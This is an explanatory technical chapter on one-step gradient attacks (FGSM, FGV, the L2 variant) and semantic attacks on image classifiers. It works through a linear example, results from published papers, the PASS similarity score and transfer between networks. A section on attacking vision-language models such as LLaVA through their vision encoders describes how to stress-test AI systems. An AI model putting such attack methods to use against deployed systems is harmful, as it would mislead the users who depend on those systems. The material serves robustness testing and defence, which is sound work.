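The success of a single step depends on the target class. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise instead of a picture and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks but 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, with an average of 75.3% over the ten classes. They warned that the success rate might fall with more classes, because a step towards one class can accidentally favour another.

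### FGS in the running example

The running example starts with a score of +1.5, and FGS moves every pixel against the sign of its weight. At ε = 0.01:

- each of the 100 pixels with large weights lowers the score by 0.01 × 1, for a total of 1.00;
- each of the 9,900 pixels with small weights lowers it by 0.01 × 0.01, for a total of 0.99.

The score falls by 1.99, to −0.49, and the classifier gives the wrong label. The probability of the correct class drops from 82% to 38%. Random changes of the same size move the score by only about 0.10. Almost half of the fall in the score comes from pixels that each have very little effect on their own.

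The loss rises from 0.20 to 0.97, though the linear approximation predicts only 0.56. The score is linear in the pixels, but the logistic loss curves upwards as the score falls. This curvature doesn't weaken the attack, because each gradient value keeps the same sign throughout the step.

The smallest ε that works is 1.5/199, or about 0.0075. But if the picture is an 8-bit file, pixels can only move in steps of 1/255. One step lowers the score by 0.78, which isn't enough. Two steps lower it by 1.56, to −0.06, so the smallest workable ε for an 8-bit picture is 2/255, or about 0.0078. An ε of 0.01 is 2.55 steps. Rounding to the nearest step would move each pixel by three steps, or 0.0118, which exceeds the limit of 0.01. Rounding towards the original picture gives two steps, and the attack still succeeds.

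Clipping can also weaken the attack. Suppose a quarter of the pixels, spread evenly over large and small weights, are already at 0 or 1, and FGS would push them outside that range. Clipping cancels those changes, so at ε = 0.01 the score falls by only 1.4925, which is not quite enough to change the label. Pictures with many pure black or white pixels can therefore need a larger ε than the formula gives.

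### Choosing ε and finding the smallest one that works

Trying several values of ε takes little compute, because ε changes the length of the step but not its direction. The tester computes the gradient once and then needs only one forward pass for each value. With a budget of 8/255 and 8-bit images, there are eight values to try.

For a linear classifier, once the label has changed, it stays changed at every larger ε unless clipping interferes. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because the gradient at the original picture may poorly predict how the outputs change further away. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's outputs for one handwritten 4 as they varied ε, and found that the wrong labels were stable over a wide range. Because they plotted only one picture, a tester should still try smaller values before recording that the attack failed at the largest.

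The smallest successful ε gives an upper limit on the L∞ distance to the nearest error. Another perturbation, with different signs, might need less.

The budget ε varies between fields. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) uses FGS at 8/255, a common choice for photographs. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) uses 0.03 and 0.04 for medical scans. One of its networks, Dilation3, fell to about 63% accuracy in its worst white-box test. A curve of accuracy against ε is more useful than a single figure because two models with the same accuracy at one budget can have very different accuracies at half that budget.

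Readers can often check whether a published test used its stated ε. FGS moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the root-mean-square change is also about ε. Many papers report distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher number means less distortion. For FGS on a scale from 0 to 1, the PSNR should be close to −20·log₁₀(ε), or 24.4 decibels at ε = 0.06. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.18 decibels for that ε on CIFAR-10, which fits. A value far from the formula's would suggest a different scale or a mistake in the code.

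### Why the effect grows with the number of pixels

In a linear model, FGS changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the n weights have an average magnitude of m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn and the change is εmn. In the running example, m = 0.0199 and n = 10,000, so the score changes by 1.99 at ε = 0.01. No pixel changes by more than 0.01 however many pixels there are, but the total effect grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the result of many tiny changes that all push the output in one direction.

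The argument also depends on the original score growing more slowly than n, because a larger score takes a larger change to overturn. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that for most inputs of a typical size, a linear model's score is about as large as ‖w‖₂. That norm grows only as √n if the distribution of weights stays the same.

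Suppose the pictures in the running example grow from 100 by 100 pixels to 200 by 200, with the same proportions of large and small weights. Then ‖w‖₁ rises fourfold to 796, while ‖w‖₂ only doubles. If the score also doubles, to 3.0, the smallest successful ε is 3.0/796, or about 0.0038, half of what it was. Real pictures aren't random inputs, and a trained model's score may grow faster than √n, so the smallest successful ε tends to fall at higher resolution, but not necessarily.

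### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues first demonstrated FGS on GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, using a perturbation with ε = 0.007 to change its label for a picture. They then measured error rates on whole test sets. Most of the experiments used MNIST digits with ε = 0.25.

The models differed in how linear they were. A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. Each hidden unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near certain points and is far from linear.

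| Model | Data and ε | Error under FGS | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on its mistakes |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% in the wrong labels |

The maxout network was wrong less often than the softmax classifier but much more confident. The RBF network still misclassified more than half the pictures, but its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean pictures to almost nothing on its mistakes. A user could therefore have rejected those answers. But the RBF network generalised poorly, so few people would choose one.

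The CIFAR-10 figure isn't directly comparable with those from modern tests. Preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

In a simpler experiment, a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by FGS at ε = 0.25. Two possible defences also had high error rates. A combination of twelve maxout networks had 91.1% error when FGS targeted all twelve together, and a generative model, which learns what the digits look like as well as how to label them, had 97.5% error.

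### Training on FGS examples and on noise

FGS was fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with an equal mix of the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its FGS version:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

They generated the altered pictures afresh as the parameters changed, so that the network always trained against attacks on its current version. As controls, they trained maxout networks on random noise with the same L∞ limit, then tested them all with FGS at ε = 0.25:

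| Training | Error under FGS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise from −ε to +ε | 90.4% |
| FGS examples | 17.9% |

The two noise results lie on either side of the untreated one, so noise training made almost no difference. The effects of noise mostly cancel, so many noisy pictures are no harder than clean ones.

The running example shows why training on noise and training on FGS samples differ so much. Noise changes the score in proportion to ‖w‖₂, while FGS changes it in proportion to ‖w‖₁. Suppose training removed the 9,900 small weights and the score stayed at 1.5. ‖w‖₂ would fall only from 10.05 to 10, so training on noise does little to encourage their removal. But ‖w‖₁ would fall from 199 to 100, which would raise the ε needed for FGS from 0.0075 to 0.015, so training on FGS samples strongly encourages it.

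For logistic regression, training on FGS examples is exactly equivalent to replacing the score s in the loss with s − ε‖w‖₁. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that the FGS penalty fades once the model classifies a picture confidently enough, while weight decay continues regardless. In the MNIST experiments, a first-layer weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training data, but FGS training worked well at ε = 0.25.

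FGS training also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. A larger maxout network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had 1.14% error with ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with FGS training.

The drop to 17.9% may overstate the network's robustness, because the researchers tested with the same one-step attack they had trained on, and a network can learn to resist one large step while remaining vulnerable to several small ones. The network also remained overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence when an FGS example fooled it.

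### Are networks too linear?

When Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples, they suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, explains that on this view the errors lie in small pockets that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and the output of a nearly linear function of thousands of pixels is easy to push in one direction. As evidence, they pointed out that a crude linear attack works, that errors along the FGS direction fill wide stretches instead of pockets, and that a softmax classifier and a maxout network usually gave the same wrong label when both misclassified a picture.

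Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every region boundary on the straight line between two inputs. They applied it to lines from a picture to an FGS version that had fooled the network, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

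The lines between pictures and their FGS versions crossed many linear regions, so the networks were not strictly linear along them. For a normally trained network, the FGS direction typically crossed more regions than a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the lines FGS crossed no more regions than random noise did.

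The linear explanation can still hold when the line crosses many regions, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients further along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average, and the researchers concluded that the assumption behind the explanation was false.

That refutes the strict version, in which the gradient is roughly constant around a picture. But FGS can work without a constant gradient, as long as the loss rises overall along one line. The rise depends on the sum of thousands of gradient values, each multiplied by +ε or −ε, and large changes in individual values can cancel in that sum. Every FGS line in the experiment ended at a picture that fooled the network, so the original gradient pointed in a useful direction even though the gradient changed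 a lot along the line.

Theoretical work supports this weaker version. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step is very likely to change the sign of a random network's output. For an input with d values, the step needs to be only about 1/√d as long as the input, which is 1% for 10,000 pixels. Montanari and Wu extended the result to networks of any width and to deeper ones. Their proof requires the network to be approximately linear along the gradient, but not in every direction around the input. Both results apply to untrained networks with random weights, and to a step along the raw gradient instead of its sign.

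More linear networks can be more robust, which is a harder problem for the phrase "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. The running example suggests why. The version with only 100 weights is exactly as linear as the original but takes twice the ε to fool, because its score is larger relative to ‖w‖₁. Near-linearity along the attack direction explains why a single step can succeed, but the step size needed depends on the slope and on how far the model is from changing its answer.

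The 2020 survey cites a further objection from Tabacof and Valle, who found shallow classifiers more vulnerable than deep ones. This finding seems compatible with the linear explanation, since the shallow softmax classifier from 2014 also did worse than the maxout network.

### FGS on models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use FGS, mostly as a quick first test or as one step of a stronger attack. The usual stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget, takes many small sign steps, and moves back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Redgrave and Crum call FGS weak by modern standards but still highly effective on models not trained to resist attacks.

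The gap between FGS and PGD varies widely. Evans and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) compares the two attacks on ConvNeXT, a more recent design. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7b, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

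| Model | ε | Clean accuracy | Under FGS | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 94.98% | 18.72% | 0% |
| ConvNeXT | 0.1 | 100% | 91.16% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b, TextCaps questions | up to 8/255 | 52% | 39% | 19% |

The ConvNeXT result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on FGS alone. An ε of 0.1 is a large budget, about 25 levels on the 8-bit scale, yet a tester who stopped at FGS would have reported that the model was very robust. FGS probably did so little damage because a single step of that length goes far beyond the area where the original gradient is accurate. A smaller ε might have done more damage, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

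Compressing a picture before the attack can make FGS more effective. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Evans and colleagues found that FGS at ε = 0.03 left ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy. When they compressed the pictures as JPEGs before applying FGS, accuracy fell to 8.5%. They argue that compression moves pictures closer to the boundary between classes. Part of the difference may come from errors that compression causes without any attack.

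For a model that answers in words, the attacker has to choose which loss to raise. The model's vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers (an embedding) that the language model uses. Xu and colleagues attack only the encoder. Their loss is the squared difference between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures, so they don't need to know the correct answer. But changing the embedding doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. On questions about bird species, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 58% to 64% under FGS. That rise may amount to only three questions, since all the scores on that set are even whole numbers, which suggests it had 50 questions.

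This loss also causes a problem for the FGS algorithm that Xu and colleagues print, which starts from the unaltered picture. The two embeddings are identical there, so their squared difference is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. In exact arithmetic, every sign is then zero and the attack returns the original picture. Since accuracy did change, either the code differed from the printed algorithm or rounding errors supplied a gradient. Their iterated attack without a random start has the same flaw, and on the TextCaps questions it did slightly less damage than FGS (42% accuracy against 39%) despite taking at least 100 steps. PGD avoids the problem by starting from a random point. Adding a little random noise before computing the gradient would let a tester use FGS with this kind of loss.

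Many recent tests of vision-language models skip the single step. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that takes repeated sign steps through the vision encoders of four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports PGD results for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, which answered 87.4% of its questions correctly on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell by 36 points at ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. The model still answered about half the questions correctly, so either the attack was far from the worst case or many questions were easy to guess without the picture.

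## One step along the raw gradient (FGV)

FGS keeps only the sign of each gradient value. The fast gradient value method (FGV) keeps the size as well, so a pixel with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far. Rozsa and colleagues use the perturbation

η = t·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where t is a positive number that sets the length of the step. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to raise the loss with little distortion should make the largest changes to the pixels that matter most. In their examples, FGS perturbations covered almost the whole picture, including the background, while FGV perturbations were more concentrated.

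### The best linear step under an L2 limit

FGS and FGV start from the same linear approximation, in which a small perturbation η raises the loss by about g·η, with g = ∇ₓJ. That product is

g·η = ‖g‖₂ × ‖η‖₂ × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. Under an L2 limit of ε, the product is largest when the perturbation uses the whole budget and points exactly along the gradient, so that cos φ = 1. The best step is therefore

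η = ε·g/‖g‖₂,

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. This is FGV with t = ε/‖g‖₂.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, had already derived a formula that covers both methods. For a limit of ε in any Lp norm, the best linear change to pixel i is

ηᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent controls how much the size of the gradient matters. For L∞ it is zero, so only the sign remains and the formula gives FGS. For L2 it is one, which gives the raw gradient. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest gradient. In the running example, that pixel would have to move by 1.5 to change the label. Pixel values only range from 0 to 1, so a real attack would have to use several pixels.

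Lyu and colleagues also perturbed handwritten digits along the raw gradient. A step with an L2 norm of 1 was hard to see. When they magnified the perturbations tenfold, part of a 2 disappeared and left something like a 7, and a 3 gained strokes that made it look like an 8. The network was simple, and deep networks trained on photographs may not give such readable gradients.

### Finding the smallest step that changes the label

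A fixed t is a poor budget because the size of the gradient depends on how confident the model is. In the running example the gradient is −c·w, with c ≈ 0.18 at a score of 1.5 and c ≈ 0.0067 at a score of 5. The same t would move the pixels 27 times less at the higher score, and a tester could mistake the tiny perturbation for robustness. Rozsa and colleagues avoid this by searching for the right length on each picture:

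1. Compute the gradient once, at the original picture.
2. Add a small multiple of it to the picture, convert the result to whole pixel values from 0 to 255, and check the label.
3. If the label hasn't changed, go back to the original picture and try a larger multiple. Keep increasing the steps until the label changes.
4. Run a binary search between the last multiple that failed and the first that worked: try the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat.
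5. Record the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

The same search works for FGS or any other fixed direction.

The search can fail in two ways, which *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) counts separately from successes. The gradient may be exactly zero at every pixel, which leaves no direction to search, or the label may stay the same however long the step, until the pixels reach 0 or 255 and can't move further. A tester should record which failure happened, because a zero gradient may only be a rounding error, as it can be for FGS when the model is very confident.

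The binary search can also miss the smallest successful step. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) that the label can change, change back and change again along one line, so they tried closely spaced lengths in order. This takes more forward passes but is less likely to skip a short interval of wrong labels.

### FGV and FGS in the running example

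In FGV, subtracting t′·w from the input lowers the score by t′‖w‖₂² = 100.99t′. The score has to fall by 1.5, so the smallest t′ that works is 1.5/100.99 ≈ 0.0149. FGS needs ε = 1.5/199 ≈ 0.0075.

| | FGS | FGV |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each of the 100 pixels with large weights | 0.0075 | 0.0149 |
| Change to each of the 9,900 pixels with small weights | 0.0075 | 0.00015 |
| L∞ norm needed to change the label | 0.0075 | 0.0149 |
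| L2 norm needed to change the label | 0.754 | 0.149 |
| Score with an L∞ limit of 0.01 | −0.49 | +0.49 |
| Score with an L2 limit of 0.3 | +0.90 | −1.51 |

With a limit of 0.01 per pixel, FGS changes the label and FGV fails, but the reverse happens with an L2 limit of 0.3. Neither attack is stronger in general, so a claim that one beats the other should specify the norm.

The gap depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) measures this with the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign, which is ‖g‖₁/(√n·‖g‖₂) when no gradient value is zero. In the running example, the cosine is 199/(100 × 10.05) ≈ 0.198, an angle of about 79 degrees. For a linear model, FGS needs 1/0.198 ≈ 5.05 times the L2 norm that FGV needs. If the gradient values followed a normal distribution, the cosine would be about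 0.8 and FGS would need only 1.25 times as much.

An attacker can also combine the two by lengthening the FGV step and clipping every change at 0.01. The 100 important pixels reach the limit and lower the score by 1.00, and the other 9,900 lower it by the remaining 0.50 by moving about 0.005 each. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.512, the smallest that changes the label within the limit of 0.01 per pixel. Testers who fit FGV to an L∞ budget should say whether they shrank the whole perturbation or clipped it, because in this example only clipping changes the label.

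Rounding to 8 bits affects FGV differently from FGS. To change the label, FGV must move the important pixels by 3.8 levels, which rounds up to 4 and is still enough. It moves the others by 0.04 of a level, which rounds to zero, so the stored FGV picture differs from the original in 100 pixels, while the stored FGS picture differs in all 10,000.

### PASS, a measure of similarity

If the norms disagree about which perturbation is smaller, a tester might prefer to ask which one a person would notice less. Rozsa and colleagues proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) for this. It has two stages:

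1. Align the altered picture with the original, using whichever shift, rotation, change of scale or change of perspective makes the two correlate best.
2. Compare the aligned pictures with the structural similarity index (SSIM), an existing measure from image compression.

SSIM compares the pictures one small window at a time; Rozsa and colleagues use windows of 11 by 11 pixels. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average brightness of the two windows, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations and s₁₂ their covariance. The similarity of the windows is the product of three terms:

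- luminance: (2m₁m₂ + C₁)/(m₁² + m₂² + C₁)
- contrast: (2s₁s₂ + C₂)/(s₁² + s₂² + C₂)
- structure: (s₁₂ + C₃)/(s₁s₂ + C₃)

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1. Rozsa and colleagues call a misclassified picture adversarial only if its PASS is above a threshold, which the tester must choose for each dataset.

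On three LeNets (small convolutional networks) trained on MNIST, FGV perturbations had noticeably larger L∞ norms than FGS perturbations but much higher PASS scores. A likely reason is that the background of the original digits has no contrast, so even faint FGS speckle there sharply lowers the contrast term in PASS, while FGV leaves the background mostly unchanged. The alignment stage of PASS probably contributes little to this result, since neither attack moves the object.

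FGV doesn't always produce an acceptable image. With a photograph of a goldfish and the network GoogLeNet, FGS reached the label "starfish" and FGV reached "loggerhead turtle", but both needed changes so large that PASS was low, and Rozsa and colleagues counted both as failures.

PASS suits shifted or rotated pictures better than a norm does, but it's still a formula. Rozsa and colleagues supported it with earlier research on SSIM instead of asking people to compare the adversarial pictures. It also hasn't become a standard measure. The survey by Yuan and colleagues lists only the paper that introduced PASS as using it.

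### Hot/cold directions and retraining

FGS and FGV give two directions per picture. Rozsa and colleagues wanted more variety for training, so they introduced the hot/cold method, which gives one direction for each wrong class. The attacker picks a wrong class to move towards (hot) and moves away from the current class (cold). At the layer just before the softmax, where each class has a score, the attacker builds a list with a positive number for the hot class, a negative number for the cold class and zeros elsewhere. The two numbers come from the model's scores for those classes. The attacker backpropagates this list to the input to get a direction, then searches for the smallest successful step as before.

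Hot/cold succeeded on almost 100% of images for every network in the later ImageNet experiments. Computing gradients from the class scores before the softmax probably helps, because the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident, while the scores can still have useful gradients.

To test the value of this variety, Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned the three LeNets, meaning that they continued training them, on different sets of altered digits. They repeated each fine-tuning three times and then measured errors on the 10,000 ordinary test digits and on 70,000 adversarial ones:

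| Digits used for fine-tuning | Error on ordinary digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| One million digits with small random distortions | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| FGS | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| FGV | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong classes | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong classes, with perturbations lengthened by 5% | 0.673% | 14.85% |

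FGV and FGS are nearly tied on adversarial digits. The FGV set had 37,663 altered digits, while the hot/cold sets had about 340,000, so the better hot/cold results may come partly from having more data. The test also favours hot/cold, because 12 of its 14 types of adversarial digit are versions of hot/cold and the other two are FGS and FGV.

Two further sets, both made with hot/cold for the five most similar classes, allow a closer comparison of signs and values. Fine-tuning on the raw directions left 21.52% error, and fine-tuning on their signs left 29.29%. But most of the test digits also came from raw directions, so this test isn't neutral either.

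The test digits were generated from the LeNets before fine-tuning, so these figures don't measure resistance to a new attack. Even the untreated networks got about a third of the digits right, because many came from one of the other two LeNets and didn't transfer. An attacker with access to a fine-tuned network would compute new gradients from it and could well cause more errors. The 14.85% also doesn't show an improvement on the 17.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for FGS training, because they attacked the trained network itself.

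### Which perturbations transfer to other networks?

Attackers who lack the target's gradients can rely on transfer, and testers use transferred pictures as a check for gradient masking. In their second 2016 paper, Rozsa and colleagues compared how well FGS, FGV and hot/cold pictures transfer between eight ImageNet networks. They chose 10,000 pictures that all eight classified correctly and searched for the smallest successful perturbation on each network. The highest FGS rates were between networks of similar design:

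| Network attacked | Network tested | FGS pictures that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 29.00% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 27.59% |
| GoogLeNet (Berkeley version) | GoogLeNet (Princeton version) | 14.23% |
| GoogLeNet (Princeton version) | GoogLeNet (Berkeley version) | 12.88% |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 12.13% |

No FGV or hot/cold rate exceeded 9.99%. Rozsa and colleagues believe FGS transfers better because it makes unnecessarily large changes to pixels that matter little to the attacked network, some of which may matter to another network.

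The running example can be used to check this explanation. Suppose a second classifier has the same signs on all its weights but puts its 100 large weights on different pixels, and also gives the picture a score of 1.5. The smallest FGS perturbation for the first classifier also lowers the second score by 1.5, so it transfers, or very nearly does. The smallest FGV perturbation lowers the second score by only 0.04, because it barely changes the pixels where the second classifier has large weights.

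The FGS pictures also had a head start in size. One FGV example, made from a photograph of a tiger shark, shows how small the raw-gradient perturbations could be:

| Network attacked | Error on ordinary ImageNet pictures | L∞ norm (levels out of 255) | L2 norm | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.6% | 1 | 15.84 | 0.9999 |
| GoogLeNet (Berkeley version) | 31.1% | 3 | 60.93 | 0.9998 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.1% | 5 | 111.43 | 0.9992 |
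| ResNet-152 | 25.1% | 9 | 165.93 | 0.9985 |

If no value changes by more than one level, the squared L2 norm equals the number of values that changed, which for VGG-16 is about 251 of the picture's 150,528. FGS can't make so small a change to a stored picture, because its smallest step moves nearly every value by one level, giving an L2 norm of about √150,528 ≈ 388. In this experiment, the FGS perturbation of a photograph could therefore be many times larger than the FGV perturbation of the same photograph, and larger perturbations tend to transfer better.

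Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured that tendency in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They attacked one ImageNet network and tested the resulting pictures on another of the same design. For each attack they tried, doubling ε from 8 to 16 levels raised the number of successes on the attacked network by less than 1%, but raised the number that transferred by more than 20%. At ε = 16, between 47% and 59% of successful FGS pictures transferred to other networks. Rozsa and colleagues concluded from their lower transfer rates that transfer was a moderate threat at most, but their attacker stopped at the smallest perturbation that worked. An attacker who couldn't test against the target would have good reason to use a larger one.

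When Liu and colleagues compared the two methods at about the same L2 norm, the ranking reversed. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and five networks, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255, which is easy to see. Raw-gradient pictures made on one network cut the accuracy of the other four to between 7% and 25%, and FGS pictures cut it less. They also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. A root-mean-square change of 80.91 was enough for every picture with the raw gradient, compared with 86.56 for FGS. They suggest that the raw gradient did better simply because it is the direction that keeps the L2 norm small, and they measured size in L2.

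The running example can produce this reversal too. Suppose the second classifier has the same 100 large weights as the first, but its small weights have random signs. FGS at ε = 0.0075 lowers the second classifier's score by about 0.75, because the changes to the other 9,900 pixels mostly cancel. FGV with the same L2 norm lowers it by about 7.5 and easily changes the label. FGS transfers better when networks agree on many weak pixels, and FGV does when they agree on a few strong ones. Real networks presumably agree on some pixels of both kinds, so anyone reporting a transfer result should state how they matched the perturbation sizes.

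Later researchers used the raw gradient in multi-step L∞ attacks. Cheng and colleagues rescaled the gradient so that each step had the same L2 norm as a sign step, then clipped the total change to ε per pixel. Replacing the sign this way raised the success rates of untargeted black-box attacks by 9.5% on average and 27.5% at most. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also replaced the sign with a scaled gradient in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, and reported better transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with smaller perturbations.

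These results are consistent with the derivation of FGS for linear models. At ε = 0.01 in the running example, the fixed-scale method of Cheng and colleagues leaves the score at +0.40 however many steps it takes, while a single FGS step lowers it to −0.49. Any advantage of the raw gradient under an L∞ limit must come from the curvature of real networks or from differences between the network used to compute the gradient and the target network.

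In the ImageNet experiments, more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations to fool, as with the tiger shark, and Rozsa and colleagues concluded that better networks are harder to fool. But a longer step along one gradient may only mean that, on a deeper network, the gradient at the original picture is a less reliable indication of which direction to move in. An attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes could find a smaller perturbation that works.

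### Names for one-step methods

Most authors don't use the name FGV, and several names refer to the same direction:

| Name | Perturbation | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (FGS, FGSM) | ε·sign(g) | nearly everyone |
| Fast gradient value (FGV) | t·g, usually with a search for t | Rozsa and colleagues |
| Fast gradient (FG) | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | Liu and colleagues |
| Fast gradient L2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | Kurakin and colleagues |
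| Fast gradient L∞ | ε·g divided by the largest absolute value in g | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Fast gradient method (FGM) | ε·sign(g) under L∞; no sign under other norms | Redgrave and Crum |

*Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a paper on transfer, still uses the names FGS and FG and gives both formulas. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit the L2-norm version to Takeru Miyato and others, and call the whole family "one-step" or "one-shot" methods. Redgrave and Crum treat FGM as the general method and FGSM as its L∞ case, so readers have to check the norm to know whether "FGM" in a paper means the sign or the raw gradient.

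FGV, FG and fast gradient L2 move the input along the same line and differ only in how the attacker sets the step's length. Fast gradient L∞ also moves along this line, but its ε is the largest change to any pixel. In the running example, fast gradient L∞ at ε = 0.01 is the shrunken FGV step that leaves the score at +0.49.

The same ε can produce perturbations of very different sizes in two of these formulas. Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on several one-step attacks, with ε up to 16 levels. The network trained on fast gradient L2 had 22.5% accuracy under a one-step sign attack at ε = 16, while a network with no adversarial training had 29.5% under the same type of attack. If they used the same values of ε in every formula, the L2 network would have trained on almost unaltered pictures, which would explain its low accuracy. For a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a sign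 step of 16 levels has an L2 norm of about 8,300, while the L2 formula gives a step with a norm of 16.

A missing sign can cause the same kind of mistake. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents the open-source attack library CleverHans, gives the FGSM formula as x + ε·∇ₓJ, with neither a sign nor a norm. This is presumably a misprint, since the text calls the method "fast gradient sign", but anyone who copied the formula into their own code would get a much weaker attack. At ε = 0.01 in the running example, that attack would move the most important pixels by only 0.0018 and lower the score from 1.50 to 1.32, while FGS lowers it to −0.49. A tester can catch the error by checking that the largest pixel change is close to ε.

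## Semantic attacks: changing colour, brightness or other visible attributes

FGS and FGV usually change a picture so little that a person may not notice. A semantic attack can change it a great deal, as long as a person would still give it the same label. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, write the condition like this: find a picture x* for which

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x),

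where F(x) is the model's label for x and Ω(x) is the label a person would give. The condition puts no limit on pixel distance, so there is no ε. The difficult part is Ω, because no formula can compute it. A tester has to choose a type of change that should leave the label alone, and then ask people whether it did.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, add that the original picture must have exactly one correct label, that the model must classify it correctly before the attack, and that people must be unable to tell the edited pictures from real ones. A photographic negative fails the last requirement because anyone can see that it is a negative, but it still counts as a semantic attack in the sense used here.

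A tester can produce the altered picture in three ways:

| Method | What the tester chooses | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | the transformation | one label per picture |
| Random search | a few parameters, their ranges and the number of trials | one label per trial |
| Optimised edit | the attributes to edit, a loss and the number of steps | gradients from the model or a substitute |

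A fixed transformation takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but the attacker can't adjust it if the model still classifies the image correctly. A random search works well with two or three parameters, but with many it rarely finds a good combination, and gradients become more useful.

### Negative images

The simplest fixed transformation is the negative, 1 − x. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on both kinds:

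| Classifier | Pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST digits | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| LeNet-5, also trained on shifted and mirrored digits | MNIST digits | 99.25% | 12.38% |
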